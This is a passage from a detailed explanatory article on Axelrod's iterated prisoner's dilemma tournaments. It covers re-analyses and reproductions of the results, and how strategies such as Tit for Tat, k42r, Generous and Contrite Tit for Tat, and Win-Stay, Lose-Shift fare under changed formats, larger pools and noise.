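Tit for Tat reached the final more often than any other program but usually lost it. It lost because two programs, Tideman and Chieruzzi's and Stein and Rapoport's, defect in the last two rounds. Against Tit for Tat, those defections earn 5 points and then 1, the same 6 that cooperation would have earned. But Tit for Tat gets 1 point from those rounds instead of 6, so it loses the match 600–595.

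In a final against Tit for Tat and Nydegger's program, Tideman and Chieruzzi's program scores 600 in each match and 596 against its own copy, for a total of 1,796, while its two rivals score 1,795 each. If all three finalists are nice programs and none is one of the two late defectors, each scores exactly 1,800 and the winner is a matter of chance.

The winner also changes when the eight nice programs play a single round robin among themselves. Rapoport and colleagues report that Tit for Tat tied for last place in this pool. In Axelrod's matrix, it ties with four other programs at 4,790 points, one point ahead of Grofman's, and Stein and Rapoport's program wins with 4,794. Whichever count is right, about five points separate first from last over eight matches.

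The re-analysis shows that the format can change the winner, but it gives little reason to think that Tideman and Chieruzzi had the better strategy. The kingmaker calculations are stronger evidence because they involve differences of several hundred points. Rapoport and colleagues wanted formats that kingmakers could not influence, but they only partly succeeded, because Downing's program still reached the final in 20.8% of the divisions.

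The most robust result supports Axelrod. Together, the eight nice programs won 99.7% of the two-stage tournaments, and the results were much the same with five groups of three. The format affected which nice program won, but other kinds of program almost never did.

### Ranking by match wins

Changing the measure of success hurts Tit for Tat's ranking more. It didn't outscore its opponent in any match, so it comes last if the organiser counts match wins. The programs by Scott Feld and Joss, which placed eleventh and twelfth on points, tie for first with twelve wins each.

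Rapoport and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.10 between the two orders, where 1 means identical orders, −1 means opposite orders and values near 0 mean unrelated ones. However, their printed table is inconsistent, because it lists Feld with the most wins but ranks Joss first by wins and Feld tied for third. The recount in the standings above gives −0.17. With only fifteen programs, neither figure is distinguishable from zero, so the safe conclusion is that high scores in this tournament did not go with winning matches.

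In a larger 2004 tournament with 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45, which chance alone would be very unlikely to produce. But that pool is a poor guide to independent entries because it included the University of Southampton team's programs, which recognised one another and colluded.

Rapoport and colleagues suspect that most of Axelrod's entrants designed their programs to outscore opponents, although the rules told them to maximise points. If so, Joss's program shows how that aim can lead to low scores. Half of its twelve wins were by six points or fewer, in matches where neither side scored more than 254. A player who cares only about the margin gains nothing from mutual cooperation, because it leaves the margin at zero, just as mutual defection does. Counting wins therefore removes the gain from cooperation that makes the game a dilemma, so points were the better measure for Axelrod's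 question.

The paper also objects that effectiveness with a given partner should not depend on what happens between other pairs of players. Tit for Tat would have scored 7,568 points however Downing's program had treated Nydegger's, but its rank does depend on other pairs' games, because a rank compares one program's results with everyone else's. The same is true of a ranking by match wins or of a knockout. The objection is therefore a good reason not to treat first place as a measure of effectiveness, but a weak reason to stop scoring by points.

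Their complaint that Axelrod never justified his choices is stronger. A total over all matches gives each opponent equal weight, as if a player were equally likely to meet any of the fifteen. Nothing in the game supports that assumption, and changing it can change the winner. Tideman and Chieruzzi would have won if the match against Graaskamp's program had counted for less than about 79% as much as each of the others.

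## Axelrod's second tournament, re-run with new entrants

A program's success depends on the programs it meets, so Axelrod did not treat one tournament as conclusive. He ran a second, much larger one and published the results in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). The tournament drew 62 entries from six countries, most of them from computer hobbyists, and Random brought the total to 63.

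Every entrant had Axelrod's report on the first tournament, including his analysis of why Tit for Tat won and his list of programs that would have beaten it. Tit for Tat won again, and only Anatol Rapoport had submitted it, although the rules let anyone submit any program, even one written by somebody else.

Each pair played five matches, and no entrant knew how long each would last. Axelrod drew five lengths once, using the random-ending rule (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds), and applied them to every pair. The average length was 151 rounds, so two programs that always cooperated with each other would average 453 points per match. Tit for Tat averaged 434.7, Danny Champion's program 433.9 and Otto Borufsen's 431.8. The winner's lead was 0.85 points per match, compared with about 4 in the first tournament.

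### Two lessons from the first tournament

Many entrants followed Axelrod's advice to be nice and forgiving. Of the 62 entries, 39 were nice, including 14 of the top 15. But being more forgiving than Tit for Tat no longer helped. Tit for Two Tats, which would have won the first tournament, came 24th when the biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second. Two people entered the revised version of Downing's program, which would also have won the first, and both copies finished in the bottom half.

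Axelrod blames entrants who had drawn a different lesson, to exploit everyone who had become nice and forgiving. One was David Gladstein, whose program Tester defects in round 1. If the opponent ever retaliates, Tester cooperates once as an apology and then plays Tit for Tat. Otherwise it cooperates in rounds 2 and 3, then defects in alternate rounds. Because Tester never defects twice in a row, Tit for Two Tats never retaliates, and it averaged only 227 points against Tester. Tit for Tat retaliated in round 2, received the apology and averaged 452.

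Craig Feathers's Tranquilizer waited longer than Tester to defect. It cooperated for a dozen rounds or more before trying an occasional defection, then defected more often if the opponent let it. Tranquilizer came only 27th and Tester 46th, because they provoked too many of the other entrants. But they lowered the scores of programs that were slow to retaliate, which helped Tit for Tat stay ahead of those programs.

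### Axelrod's variants and simulation

Axelrod wanted to know whether Tit for Tat would have won with a different mix of opponents. He began by looking for a few programs that could represent the whole pool, and found that a program's scores against just five opponents predict its tournament average T:

T = 120 + 0.202·S₆ + 0.198·S₃₀ + 0.110·S₃₅ + 0.072·S₄₆ + 0.086·S₂₇

Each S is the program's score against the entrant whose final rank is the subscript. The formula accounts for 96% of the variance in the averages. Axelrod then calculated the results of six hypothetical tournaments. Five of them each multiply the weight of one representative by five, and the sixth does the same for the residual, the part of each program's score that the formula does not predict.

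| What gets five times its weight | Winner | Lead over second place (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Graaskamp and Katzen's program (6th) | Tit for Tat | 0.9 |
| Revised State Transition (30th) | Leyland's program | about 22 |
| Ruler (35th) | Tit for Tat | 0.9 |
| Tester (46th) | Tit for Tat | 3.0 |
| Tranquilizer (27th) | Tit for Tat | 1.5 |
| Residual | Tit for Tat | about 0.5 |

Axelrod reported the winners, and the leads are calculated from the scores in his book. He took Tit for Tat's five wins out of six as strong evidence that its victory was robust. The other re-run was won by a strategy from Robert Leyland of New Zealand that had finished only 49th in the real tournament. It starts by cooperating and then tests how far it can exploit the other player, and it was able to exploit Revised State Transition heavily.

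The evidence is weaker than the number of wins suggests. The first three representatives in the table are nice, so every nice program scores 453 against them. Multiplying their weight adds the same amount to every nice program's total and cannot change how those programs rank against each other. This is why Tit for Tat leads Champion's program by 0.85 points in two of the variants, just as it does in the real tournament.

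The formula also does not explain why Tit for Tat came first. It predicts about 421 points for Tit for Tat, the same for Graaskamp and Katzen's program, which finished sixth, and about 2 points more for Richard Hufford's, which finished 16th. Tit for Tat's lead came from matches whose results the five representatives do not predict.

As another check, Axelrod simulated future tournaments. All the programs started with equal shares of a population. In each generation, he multiplied each program's share by its average score against the current population, then rescaled the shares to add up to 1. A program that scored above the average therefore became more common, and the others faced it more often.

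By generation 50, the programs from the bottom third of the ranking had almost disappeared. Paul Harrington's program, the only one in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about 200 generations. By then the programs it exploited were dying out, and by generation 1,000 it had died out too. Tit for Tat held first place throughout and was still growing faster than any other program at the end.

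Harrington's decline is the more informative result, because it shows that success at the expense of weak programs may not last if people stop using those programs. Tit for Tat's continued lead is less surprising, because it started as the highest scorer and the simulation never introduces a new program that might overtake it. Nice programs all score 3 points per round with one another, so the differences between them shrink as exploiters disappear, and a population of only nice programs would stop changing.

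### Running the original code 25,000 times

The Fortran code for the 63 programs survives on a University of Michigan website, although the final code that ran the tournament does not. Vincent Knight, Owen Campbell and colleagues describe in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* how they made the programs run on modern computers. They changed as little as possible and wrote software that lets the Axelrod-Python library call the original functions, which spared them the guesswork of the first tournament's reconstruction. (Knight's publications page lists the paper as a preprint.)

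They ran the whole tournament 25,000 times, using the same five match lengths each time.

| Program | Place in 1980 | Place in the reproduction | Points per round in 1980 | Points per round in the reproduction | Runs won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 1 | 2.879 | 2.878 | 63.2% |
| Champion | 2 | 12 | 2.873 | 2.791 | 0% |
| Borufsen (k42r) | 3 | 2 | 2.859 | 2.861 | 31.4% |
| Cave | 4 | 4 | 2.833 | 2.826 | 0% |
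| W. Adams | 5 | 3 | 2.828 | 2.826 | 0.4% |
| Graaskamp and Katzen | 6 | 9 | 2.819 | 2.810 | 1.0% |
| Harrington | 8 | 5 | 2.818 | 2.826 | 2.3% |

Tit for Tat has the highest average score, but other programs won more than a third of the runs. If the surviving code matches what Axelrod ran, his tournament could easily have had a different winner, most likely Borufsen's program. Even Leyland's program, which placed 49th in 1980, won 0.8% of the runs.

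The rest of the ranking held up well. Forty of the 63 programs changed places, but most moved by only one to three. Knight and colleagues also refitted Axelrod's formula to the new scores and found that the same five opponents accounted for 95.7% of the variance, almost as much as in 1980. (They give Axelrod's own figure as 97.9%, but that is the correlation, 0.979, before squaring.)

Champion's program is the main exception. It cooperates for the first ten rounds and plays Tit for Tat for the next fifteen. After that, it defects only if the opponent has just defected, has cooperated in fewer than 60% of rounds so far, and has a cooperation rate below a random number between 0 and 1.

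The surviving version counts the opponent's cooperative moves but, because of a bug, does not reset the count between matches. If the old count carries over, the new opponent looks more cooperative than it is, and the program retaliates too rarely. Nobody knows whether this happened in 1980, since the error would have had no effect if Axelrod ran each match separately.

The likeliest explanation for the lower rank of Champion's program in the reproduction is that Axelrod ran a different version of it, or that the carried-over count somehow helped it. The bug cannot have lowered its rank, because Knight and colleagues corrected it before the runs in which the program came 12th. A version they wrote from Axelrod's published description fell by a similar amount. Bad luck in the reproduction is also implausible, because the program did better than the second- or third-placed program in only one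 of the 25,000 runs, and none of the other fourteen programs in the original top fifteen differs from its 1980 average by more than 0.01 points per round.

### How Borufsen's program works

Borufsen's program, which has the function name k42r in the Fortran code, is Tit for Tat with three additions. Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.axelrod_second* gives the rules:

- After three rounds in a row in which both players defect, it cooperates once.
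- If the two players have been taking turns defecting for long enough, it cooperates the next time it would have defected.
- In round 27, and every 25 rounds after that, it reviews the opponent's recent moves. If the opponent seems hostile or random, it defects until the next review.

k42r classifies an opponent as hostile if it cooperated fewer than three times in the last 25 rounds. It classifies an opponent as random if it cooperated 8 to 17 times in those rounds and fewer than 70% of those moves came straight after k42r had cooperated. A reciprocating opponent would usually cooperate after k42r does, so a low percentage suggests that the opponent is not responding to k42r's moves.

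The second addition deals with the echo effects that hurt Tit for Tat in the first tournament. Suppose an opponent plays Tit for Tat except for one unprovoked defection in round 10.

| Round | Opponent | k42r |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | defects | cooperates |
| 11 | cooperates | defects |
| 12 | defects | cooperates |
| 13 | cooperates | defects |
| 14 | defects | cooperates |
| 15 | cooperates | cooperates |

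Tit for Tat would defect in round 15 and keep the exchange going for the rest of the match, but k42r restores cooperation by leaving one defection unanswered. The two additions work together. When k42r cooperates after a run of mutual defection, an opponent playing Tit for Tat cooperates in the next round. This leads to alternating defections, which k42r then ends too.

The periodic review makes up for another weakness of Tit for Tat, which keeps returning to cooperation with opponents that don't respond to its moves. Axelrod observed that several of the best entries were variations on Tit for Tat with a check of this kind, and that none improved on the original. He thought such checks often led programs to stop trying to cooperate with opponents that a more patient program could have brought to cooperate. In the reproduction, k42r finished 0.017 points per round behind Tit for Tat, so its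 additions did little harm in this pool, and they help in others. k42r has 77 statements to Tit for Tat's 5, which makes it a difficult case for Axelrod's advice against being too clever.

### Adding one to four newcomers

The Axelrod-Python library has 209 strategies that did not play in 1980. Knight and colleagues calculated what would have happened if Axelrod had received any one, two, three or four of them as extra entries. To avoid running all 78.8 million of these tournaments, they played every program against every other, with 250 repetitions of each match length, and added up the relevant scores for each set of entrants.

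| Newcomers | Possible fields | Won by Tit for Tat | Won by k42r | Won by a newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% | 0% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% | 1.8% |

Tit for Tat always wins the original field when scores are averaged over many repetitions, and it loses first place when any one of 32 of the 209 newcomers is added. Knight and colleagues say that adding one newcomer raises its chance of winning from 63% to about 85%. But the 63% is the share of single runs it won in the reproduction, where luck often decided the winner, while the new figures appear to rest on average scores. The 85% should therefore be compared with 100%.

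The recovery with four newcomers is harder to understand, because adding four strategies drawn from the same 209 should normally change the result more than adding three, and in the same direction. Knight and colleagues note the pattern but don't explain it, so there is less reason to trust the last row than the others.

Fields like these are a weak test of robustness, because even with four newcomers, 63 of the 67 programs (94%) are Axelrod's. Tit for Tat leads k42r by an average of 0.017 points per round, or about 1.1 points in total over 63 opponents. A single newcomer can therefore reverse their order only if k42r scores at least 1.1 points per round more against it than Tit for Tat does. A second copy of Random would not be enough, since even the best reply to Random scores only 0.75 points per round more against it than Tit for Tat does. A program that gets locked into mutual defection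 with Tit for Tat but not with k42r could reverse the order.

Still, none of the 209 strategies could win by entering alone, although some came from modern search methods. Tit for Tat suited Axelrod's pool extremely well, partly because the entrants had designed their programs with it in mind. They all knew it had won the first tournament and could expect to meet it or something similar, so they had good reason to write programs that cooperated with it. Tester's apology is an example. Axelrod says that Tit for Tat may have benefited from this.

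The benefit shows in Tit for Tat's scores against programs that were not nice, which rose from an average of 1.98 points per round in the first tournament to 2.68 in the second. The first figure is about what a player gets when both players cooperate in half the rounds and both defect in the rest, and the second is not far below the 3 points for steady mutual cooperation. Both figures follow from Axelrod's published results. The pool had also become more cooperative. Entrants averaged 2.60 points per round, up from 2.10, and programs cooperated in 75% of their moves in the reproduction.

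Knight concludes in a blog post that Tit for Tat's wins with added entrants show "quite the opposite" of strength, and that "generalising from that tournament is a mistake." The second point is fair, but the first goes too far. Evidence that Tit for Tat is weak in other pools has to come from tournaments with different opponents, not from its wins in a favourable pool.

### Larger pools and a little noise

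Knight and colleagues ran several such tournaments. In the first, they added the strategies from Stewart and Plotkin's 2012 tournament to Axelrod's 63. The winner was ZD-GTFT-2, a generous zero-determinant strategy, with 2.834 points per round. k42r came second, followed by a version of Tit for Tat that sometimes forgives defections. Tit for Tat itself came fourth, only 0.022 points per round behind the winner. The cooperation rate was 73%, almost as high as in Axelrod's pool.

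The next tournament combined the original programs with the library's 209 others, for a total of 272. A trained program called EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 won with 2.802 points per round. The best of the original entrants, k42r, came 16th, and Tit for Tat came 57th. Computer searches had also produced ten of the other fourteen programs that finished ahead of k42r.

Programs in this pool cooperated less often, in about 63% of their moves. The leading programs cooperated with one another but appeared to exploit weaker opponents, which Tit for Tat never does. Tit for Tat lost little by this restraint in Axelrod's pool, because attempts at exploitation usually provoked retaliation. The library has more opponents that a well-tuned program can exploit safely.

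The library isn't a neutral sample of strategies, because people contributed to it for their own reasons and it includes several closely related products of the same search methods. Tit for Tat came 57th out of 272, which is still better than almost four-fifths of the field. The result shows that Tit for Tat doesn't win in every large and varied pool, but it doesn't show that Tit for Tat does badly in most of them.

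Knight and colleagues also ran both of these pools with noise.

| Pool | Noise | Best original entrant | Place of k42r | Place of Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's 63 | none | Tit for Tat (1st) | 2 | 1 |
| Axelrod's 63 | 1% | M. Batell (1st) | 10 | 28 |
| All 272 | none | Borufsen, k42r (16th) | 16 | 57 |
| All 272 | 1% | M. Batell (5th) | 25 | 70 |
| All 272 | 5% | Dawes and M. Batell (3rd) | 21 | 69 |

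When one move in a hundred was reversed, Tit for Tat fell from first to 28th in the same pool, because a single accidental defection can start a long exchange of retaliation. The strategy k42r fell only to tenth because it can break off such exchanges. The new winner was Mark Batell's strategy, which had come 47th in 1980. It cooperated in 61% of its moves, compared with 65% for the pool on average and 70% for Tit for Tat.

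The entrants of 1980 had no reason to prepare for noise. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that many would probably have written more forgiving programs if the rules had included it, so the noisy ranking is not a fair measure of their skill. It does show that changing one setting can greatly reorder the same 63 programs, even with the same payoffs and match lengths.

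## Tournaments in which moves are sometimes reversed by error

Tit for Tat fell so far in the noisy re-run partly because two Tit for Tat players keep retaliating against each other after one accidental defection.

### From one accident to random play

Suppose that A and B both play Tit for Tat, and that errors turn A's intended cooperation into defection in rounds 3 and 6.

| Round | A | B | Points (A–B) |
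|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3–3 |
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | 3–3 |
| 3 | defects by error | cooperates | 5–0 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0–5 |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | 5–0 |
| 6 | defects by error | defects | 1–1 |
| 7 | defects | defects | 1–1 |
| 8 | defects | defects | 1–1 |

After the first error, the players take turns defecting and average 2.5 points per round instead of 3. The second error leaves them both defecting every round, for 1 point each. If it had instead turned B's defection in round 6 into cooperation, both players would have gone back to cooperating. A second error is therefore as likely to restore cooperation as to cause mutual defection. A single error during mutual defection starts the alternation again.

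The long-run average follows from the way the moves copy one another. A's move in round 1 determines B's in round 2, which determines A's in round 3, and so on. B's move in round 1 starts a second chain, and the two chains never affect each other. An error reverses every later move in its own chain until the next error in that chain. If e is the error rate, the chance that a given player cooperates in round t is

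½ + ½(1 − 2e)^t.

The second term shrinks towards zero, so each player eventually cooperates half the time. Because the chains are independent, all four combinations of moves become equally common, and the average is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points per round, the same as for two players who choose at random. Wu and Axelrod (1995) report in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Per Molander proved in 1985 that any amount of noise brings two Tit for Tat players down to this level.

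The error rate affects only how quickly the pair gets there. In a 200-round match, the formula gives these averages:

| Error rate | Average per round, two Tit for Tat players |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 |
| 0.1% | 2.90 |
| 1% | 2.46 |
| 10% | 2.27 |

Noise lowers Grim's score more, because two Grim players will both try to defect in every round after the first error. At 1% noise, that error comes after about 50 rounds on average.

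### Forgiving at random

Generous Tit for Tat cooperates after cooperation, as Tit for Tat does, but also cooperates after a defection with some probability q. Between two such players, each retaliation therefore has a chance q of not happening, which ends the exchange, so an accidental defection leads to (1 − q)/q further defections on average. The pair earns 5 points instead of 6 in each round with a one-sided defection, so it loses 1/q points in total on average. That is 10 points if q is 10% and 3 points if q is one third.

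More forgiveness repairs accidents faster, but above a certain level it makes deliberate defection profitable. An opponent that defects once gains T − R, or 2 points, straight away. With probability 1 − q, Generous Tit for Tat retaliates, and an opponent that has gone back to cooperating then loses R − S, or 3 points. The single defection doesn't pay as long as 2 < 3(1 − q), which means that q must be below 1/3. An opponent that defects in every round averages qT + (1 − q)P, and this is less than R as long as q is below 1/2. The general limit on forgiveness is the smaller of the two values:

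min(1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)).

Axelrod-Python sets q equal to this limit, which is 1/3 with the usual payoffs. At that value, an opponent neither gains nor loses by defecting once. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated an evolving population with errors in 1992 and found that Generous Tit for Tat with this much forgiveness prevailed over Tit for Tat, as Patrick Grim (1996) recounts.

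The limit makes defection unprofitable only for opponents that adjust their play. Always Defect never adjusts, and against it Generous Tit for Tat gives up q points per round and adds 4q to Always Defect's score. With q at one third, Always Defect averages 2.33 points per round and Generous Tit for Tat averages 0.67.

People can exploit forgiveness too. *The Complexity of Cooperation* (1997) describes a nine-round game that Axelrod staged in 1988 between an American defence analyst, Catherine Kelleher, and a Soviet one, Sergei Blagovolin. Each move had a one-in-six chance of being reversed. Kelleher defected six times, and Blagovolin attributed most of the defections to error because he expected Americans, and women in particular, to be cooperative. Kelleher had expected him to think so and had defected on purpose. She won 25–15, although by Axelrod's calculation the score would have been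 27–22 if both had played Tit for Tat and accepted retaliation for their own accidental defections.

### Accepting retaliation for one's own accidents

Contrite Tit for Tat has three states, which Wu and Axelrod call content, provoked and contrite. It starts content and cooperates. If the opponent defects against it, it becomes provoked and defects until the opponent cooperates. If it defects by accident while the opponent cooperates, it becomes contrite and keeps trying to cooperate until it succeeds, even if the opponent has retaliated in the meantime.

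When two players both use Contrite Tit for Tat and A defects by accident, B retaliates once, A does not retaliate in turn, and both then cooperate. Together they lose 2 points. Always Defect gains almost nothing from this forgiveness, because Contrite Tit for Tat excuses only defections that its own accidents provoked.

But contrition does not correct the other player's accidents. If a Tit for Tat player defects by accident against Contrite Tit for Tat, the contrite player retaliates, Tit for Tat retaliates back, and the two keep alternating defections until another error.

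Contrition also needs information that some tournaments do not supply. Au and Nau (2006), in *Accident or Intention*, consider it less useful when a program cannot tell whether noise has altered its own move. They also distinguish errors in carrying out a move from misperceptions, in which a player sees a move that the opponent did not make. If B mistakenly sees A defect, B retaliates, and A, knowing it cooperated, has no reason to be contrite. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) likewise treats contrition as a repair that relies on public information about each player's standing.

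In *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (2000), Axelrod discusses a simpler rule called Moderate Envy, which gets a similar result by counting defections. It defects whenever the opponent has defected more often than it has, so without errors it plays exactly like Tit for Tat. If it defects by accident, it is one defection ahead, so a single retaliation only evens the count and it continues to cooperate.

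### Win-Stay, Lose-Shift

Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move after scoring T or R and changes its move after scoring P or S. It therefore cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects if they made different ones.

Two such players recover from an error within two rounds. If A defects by error, A scores 5 and keeps defecting, while B scores 0 and switches to defection. Both score 1 in the next round, so both switch back to cooperation. Between them they lose 5 points to the error, more than two contrite players would lose but less than two generous ones with q at 10%.

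Its readiness to cooperate after mutual defection is also its main weakness. Against Always Defect, it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so it averages only half a point per round. Always Defect collects T and P in turn. For mutual cooperation to earn an opponent more than constant defection does in the long run, the payoffs must satisfy

R > (T + P)/2.

Without errors, the usual payoffs give Always Defect an average of 3 points per round against Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, the same as two Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players average together. Wu and Axelrod point out that Always Defect does better whenever the match might end, because its 5-point rounds come before its 1-point rounds. Noise also favours it slightly. At an error rate of 1%, Always Defect averages 2.985 points per round, while two Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players average 2.95.

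This makes it surprising that Win-Stay, Lose-Shift was the most successful strategy in a noisy evolutionary simulation that Nowak and Sigmund published in 1993. Their simulation differed from a tournament in ways that helped the strategy. Every strategy consisted of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round, and payoffs were long-run averages. Such a population can contain close variants of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift that resist Always Defect better. If a variant cooperates after mutual defection with probability x instead of always, Always Defect averages 1 + 4x/(1 + x) against it without errors, which is below 3 for any x below 1 and is 2.89 at x = 0.9.

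Win-Stay, Lose-Shift also exploits players that never retaliate, which Tit for Tat does not. If it defects by accident against Always Cooperate, it earns 5 points and keeps defecting until another accident occurs.

### How the choice depends on opponents and errors

The next table shows average scores per round, calculated from the strategies' rules, for very long matches in which 1% of each player's moves are reversed by error.

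| Strategy | v. own copy | v. Tit for Tat | v. Always Cooperate | v. Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3.01 | 1.02 |
| Generous, q = 10% | 2.91 | 2.82 | 3.01 | 0.92 |
| Generous, q = 1/3 | 2.97 | 2.92 | 3.00 | 0.69 |
| Contrite | 2.98 | 2.54 | 3.01 | 1.02 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 2.95 | 2.25 | 3.97 | 0.54 |

Of the four repairs, only the 10% version of Generous Tit for Tat never has or shares the highest score against any of these opponents. It can still be the best choice in a mixed pool. If all the opponents play either Tit for Tat or Always Defect, and fewer than 31% play Always Defect, forgiving a third of defections scores highest. Between 31% and 74%, forgiving 10% scores highest, and above 74%, Contrite Tit for Tat does.

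The error rate changes these boundaries. When 10% of moves are reversed, forgiving a third of defections beats forgiving 10% of them until Always Defect makes up 44% of the opponents. In a pool with 40% Always Defect, the less forgiving version is better at a 1% error rate and the more forgiving one at 10%. Restoring cooperation quickly matters more when errors are more frequent, even though the extra forgiveness still benefits exploiters.

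### Noisy tournaments from 1984 to 1995

The first noisy tournaments gave mixed results for Tit for Tat. Axelrod re-ran his first tournament with a 1% chance of misperception, and Tit for Tat still came first, according to Au and Nau. They also report that Christian Donninger re-ran the second tournament in 1986 with a 10% chance of misperception, and that Tit for Tat came sixth of 21. The two re-runs differ in both their pools and their error rates, so they cannot show which of the two made the difference. The pool alone can matter a great deal, since 1% noise left Tit for Tat in first place among the entrants of the first tournament but not among those of the second. (The second result comes from a re-run with reversed moves instead of misperceptions.)

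*When in Doubt* (Bendor, Kramer and Stout, 1991) reports a new tournament run to look for strategies that cope with noise. The successful strategies were generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did. Tit for Tat, which returns exactly what it receives, did rather poorly.

Nowak and Sigmund's 1993 result made Axelrod curious about how Win-Stay, Lose-Shift would do against a more varied set of opponents. He and the game theorist Jianzhong Wu tested four new strategies against the 63 programs from the second tournament, reversing 1% of all moves, and averaged the scores over 20 repetitions.

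| New strategy | Result against the 63 original programs |
|---|---|
| Generous Tit for Tat (q = 10%) | scored more than all 63 |
| Contrite Tit for Tat | scored more than all but 5 |
| Generous Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | scored less than 48 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | scored less than 55 |

The generous version of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift cooperates in 10% of the rounds in which the original would defect. Wu and Axelrod also varied the noise from 0.1% to 10%. Generous and Contrite Tit for Tat did well at every level, and both versions of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift did badly. Generous Tit for Tat had a small advantage at low noise, and Contrite Tit for Tat had one when the noise was above 1%.

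The original programs were not designed for noise, which probably helped Generous Tit for Tat. It can end a cycle of retaliation whichever player started it, while Contrite Tit for Tat depends on its opponents to correct their own errors. Wu and Axelrod repeated Axelrod's population simulation with all 67 strategies and 1% noise to see what would happen as badly adapted programs became rarer.

Generous Tit for Tat had some early success and then faded. Harrington's program, the exploiter that had flourished and died out in Axelrod's original simulation, again did well for a few hundred generations before declining. Contrite Tit for Tat was in the lead by generation 1,000 and made up 97% of the population by generation 2,000. Both versions of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift had fallen below one part in a million by generation 100.

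Contrite Tit for Tat's success fits the scores in the table of long matches. As it spreads, it plays more often against copies of itself, and two contrite players average 2.98 points per round, compared with 2.91 for two generous players with q at 10%. But the simulation is weaker evidence that contrition is better than generosity in general, because it included only one level of generosity. Two players that forgive a third of defections average 2.97, so they would have competed much more closely with Contrite Tit for Tat once the exploiters had gone.

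Nowak and Sigmund tested Win-Stay, Lose-Shift among strategies that respond only to the previous round, whereas Axelrod's pool included many programs with longer memories and several that looked for opponents to exploit. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and Wu and Axelrod's conclusion that the strategy is not robust is fair for varied pools like theirs.

### Telling accidents from intentions

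Generous Tit for Tat forgives every opponent's defections at the same rate, whether or not they are accidental. Au and Nau tried to distinguish accidental defections from deliberate ones with a program called the Derived Belief Strategy (DBS). It builds a model of the opponent during the match, on the reasoning that a defection by a reliable cooperator is probably an accident, while one by an erratic player might not be.

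DBS starts by assuming that the opponent plays Tit for Tat. It keeps a separate record of what the opponent does after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. If the opponent responds to an outcome the same way several times in a row, DBS treats the response as a fixed rule, such as "cooperates after mutual cooperation". It then searches possible continuations of the match for the move that should score most against its model of the opponent.

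When a move breaks one of these rules, DBS goes through the following steps:

1. It marks the rule as violated but continues to play as if the rule still held.
2. If the opponent follows the rule the next time it applies, DBS resets its count of violations to zero and treats the exception as noise.
3. If the count passes a threshold, DBS concludes that the opponent has changed its behaviour and begins to learn new rules. In the most successful version, the threshold was four.

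An average of the opponent's recent moves would be simpler, but clusters of errors can distort it. Au and Nau calculate that, with 10% noise and 200 rounds, there is an 84% chance that errors will reverse the same player's moves in two consecutive rounds. Their averaging method gives each past observation three quarters of the weight of the next one. If a player had always cooperated, two accidental defections in a row would therefore cut its estimated chance of cooperating from 100% to about 56%, which might be low enough to end cooperation. DBS uses such averages only where it has found no fixed rule.

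DBS came third of 165 in a 2005 competition with 10% noise. Against programs that did not collude, DBS and its opponent both cooperated in 54% of rounds, compared with 55% for Tit for Two Tats and 33% for Tit for Tat. But DBS was exploited less often than either, cooperating while its opponent defected in 15% of rounds. The figure was 20% for each of the other two.

Checking for errors makes DBS slower to respond to real changes in an opponent's behavior. Au and Nau describe a "hypocrite" that usually plays Tit for Tat but occasionally defects without provocation. DBS cannot distinguish these defections from errors, so the hypocrite can gain extra points as long as it does not defect too often. DBS also works best against opponents with mostly fixed rules, because a player that chooses at random gives it no reliable pattern for judging a suspicious move.

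In *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Hutter (2023) uses the error rate to limit what a hypocrite can gain. His program, Longterm Tit for Tat, counts how often the opponent has defected after the program cooperated, and keeps cooperating as long as that count is less than two standard deviations above what noise alone would produce. With 5% noise and 100 rounds of cooperation, noise would produce about 5 such defections, and the program would tolerate up to 9. The number of extra defections it tolerates grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so their share of the match shrinks towards zero. The program must know the error rate or estimate it from how often its own moves are reversed.

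Longterm Tit for Tat outscored both Generous and Contrite Tit for Tat against the 239 strategies then in the Axelrod-Python library, especially at high noise, but it scored lower than the best programs. Hutter therefore combined it with a second program that models the opponent and plays the best reply to the model. The combination switches to the second program when the expected gain is large enough. It outscored every earlier strategy he compared it with at noise levels of 0%, 1%, 5% and 10%.

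The switch can destroy a cooperative relationship if the model is wrong. Hutter notes that this risk matters less when errors are frequent, because an error will soon end cooperation with an unforgiving opponent like Grim whatever the program does. A program should therefore give up on cooperation sooner at high noise levels, but for simplicity he used the same switching rule at every level.

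## Changing the match length and the payoffs

Tit for Tat can punish a defection only in a later round, so a defection in the last round goes unpunished. Shorter matches leave fewer rounds for punishment, and a larger temptation payoff increases the number of rounds needed to cancel the gain from defecting.

### Defecting just before a known end

Against Tit for Tat, a player that defects only in the last of 200 rounds scores 602 instead of 600. An opponent that expects this can gain 2 points by defecting in round 199. In the table, D0 is Tit for Tat, and D1, D2 and D3 play Tit for Tat but always defect in the last one, two or three rounds.

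| Score of the row program | v. D0 | v. D1 | v. D2 | v. D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 600 | 597 | 595 | 593 |
| D1 | 602 | 598 | 595 | 593 |
| D2 | 600 | 600 | 596 | 593 |
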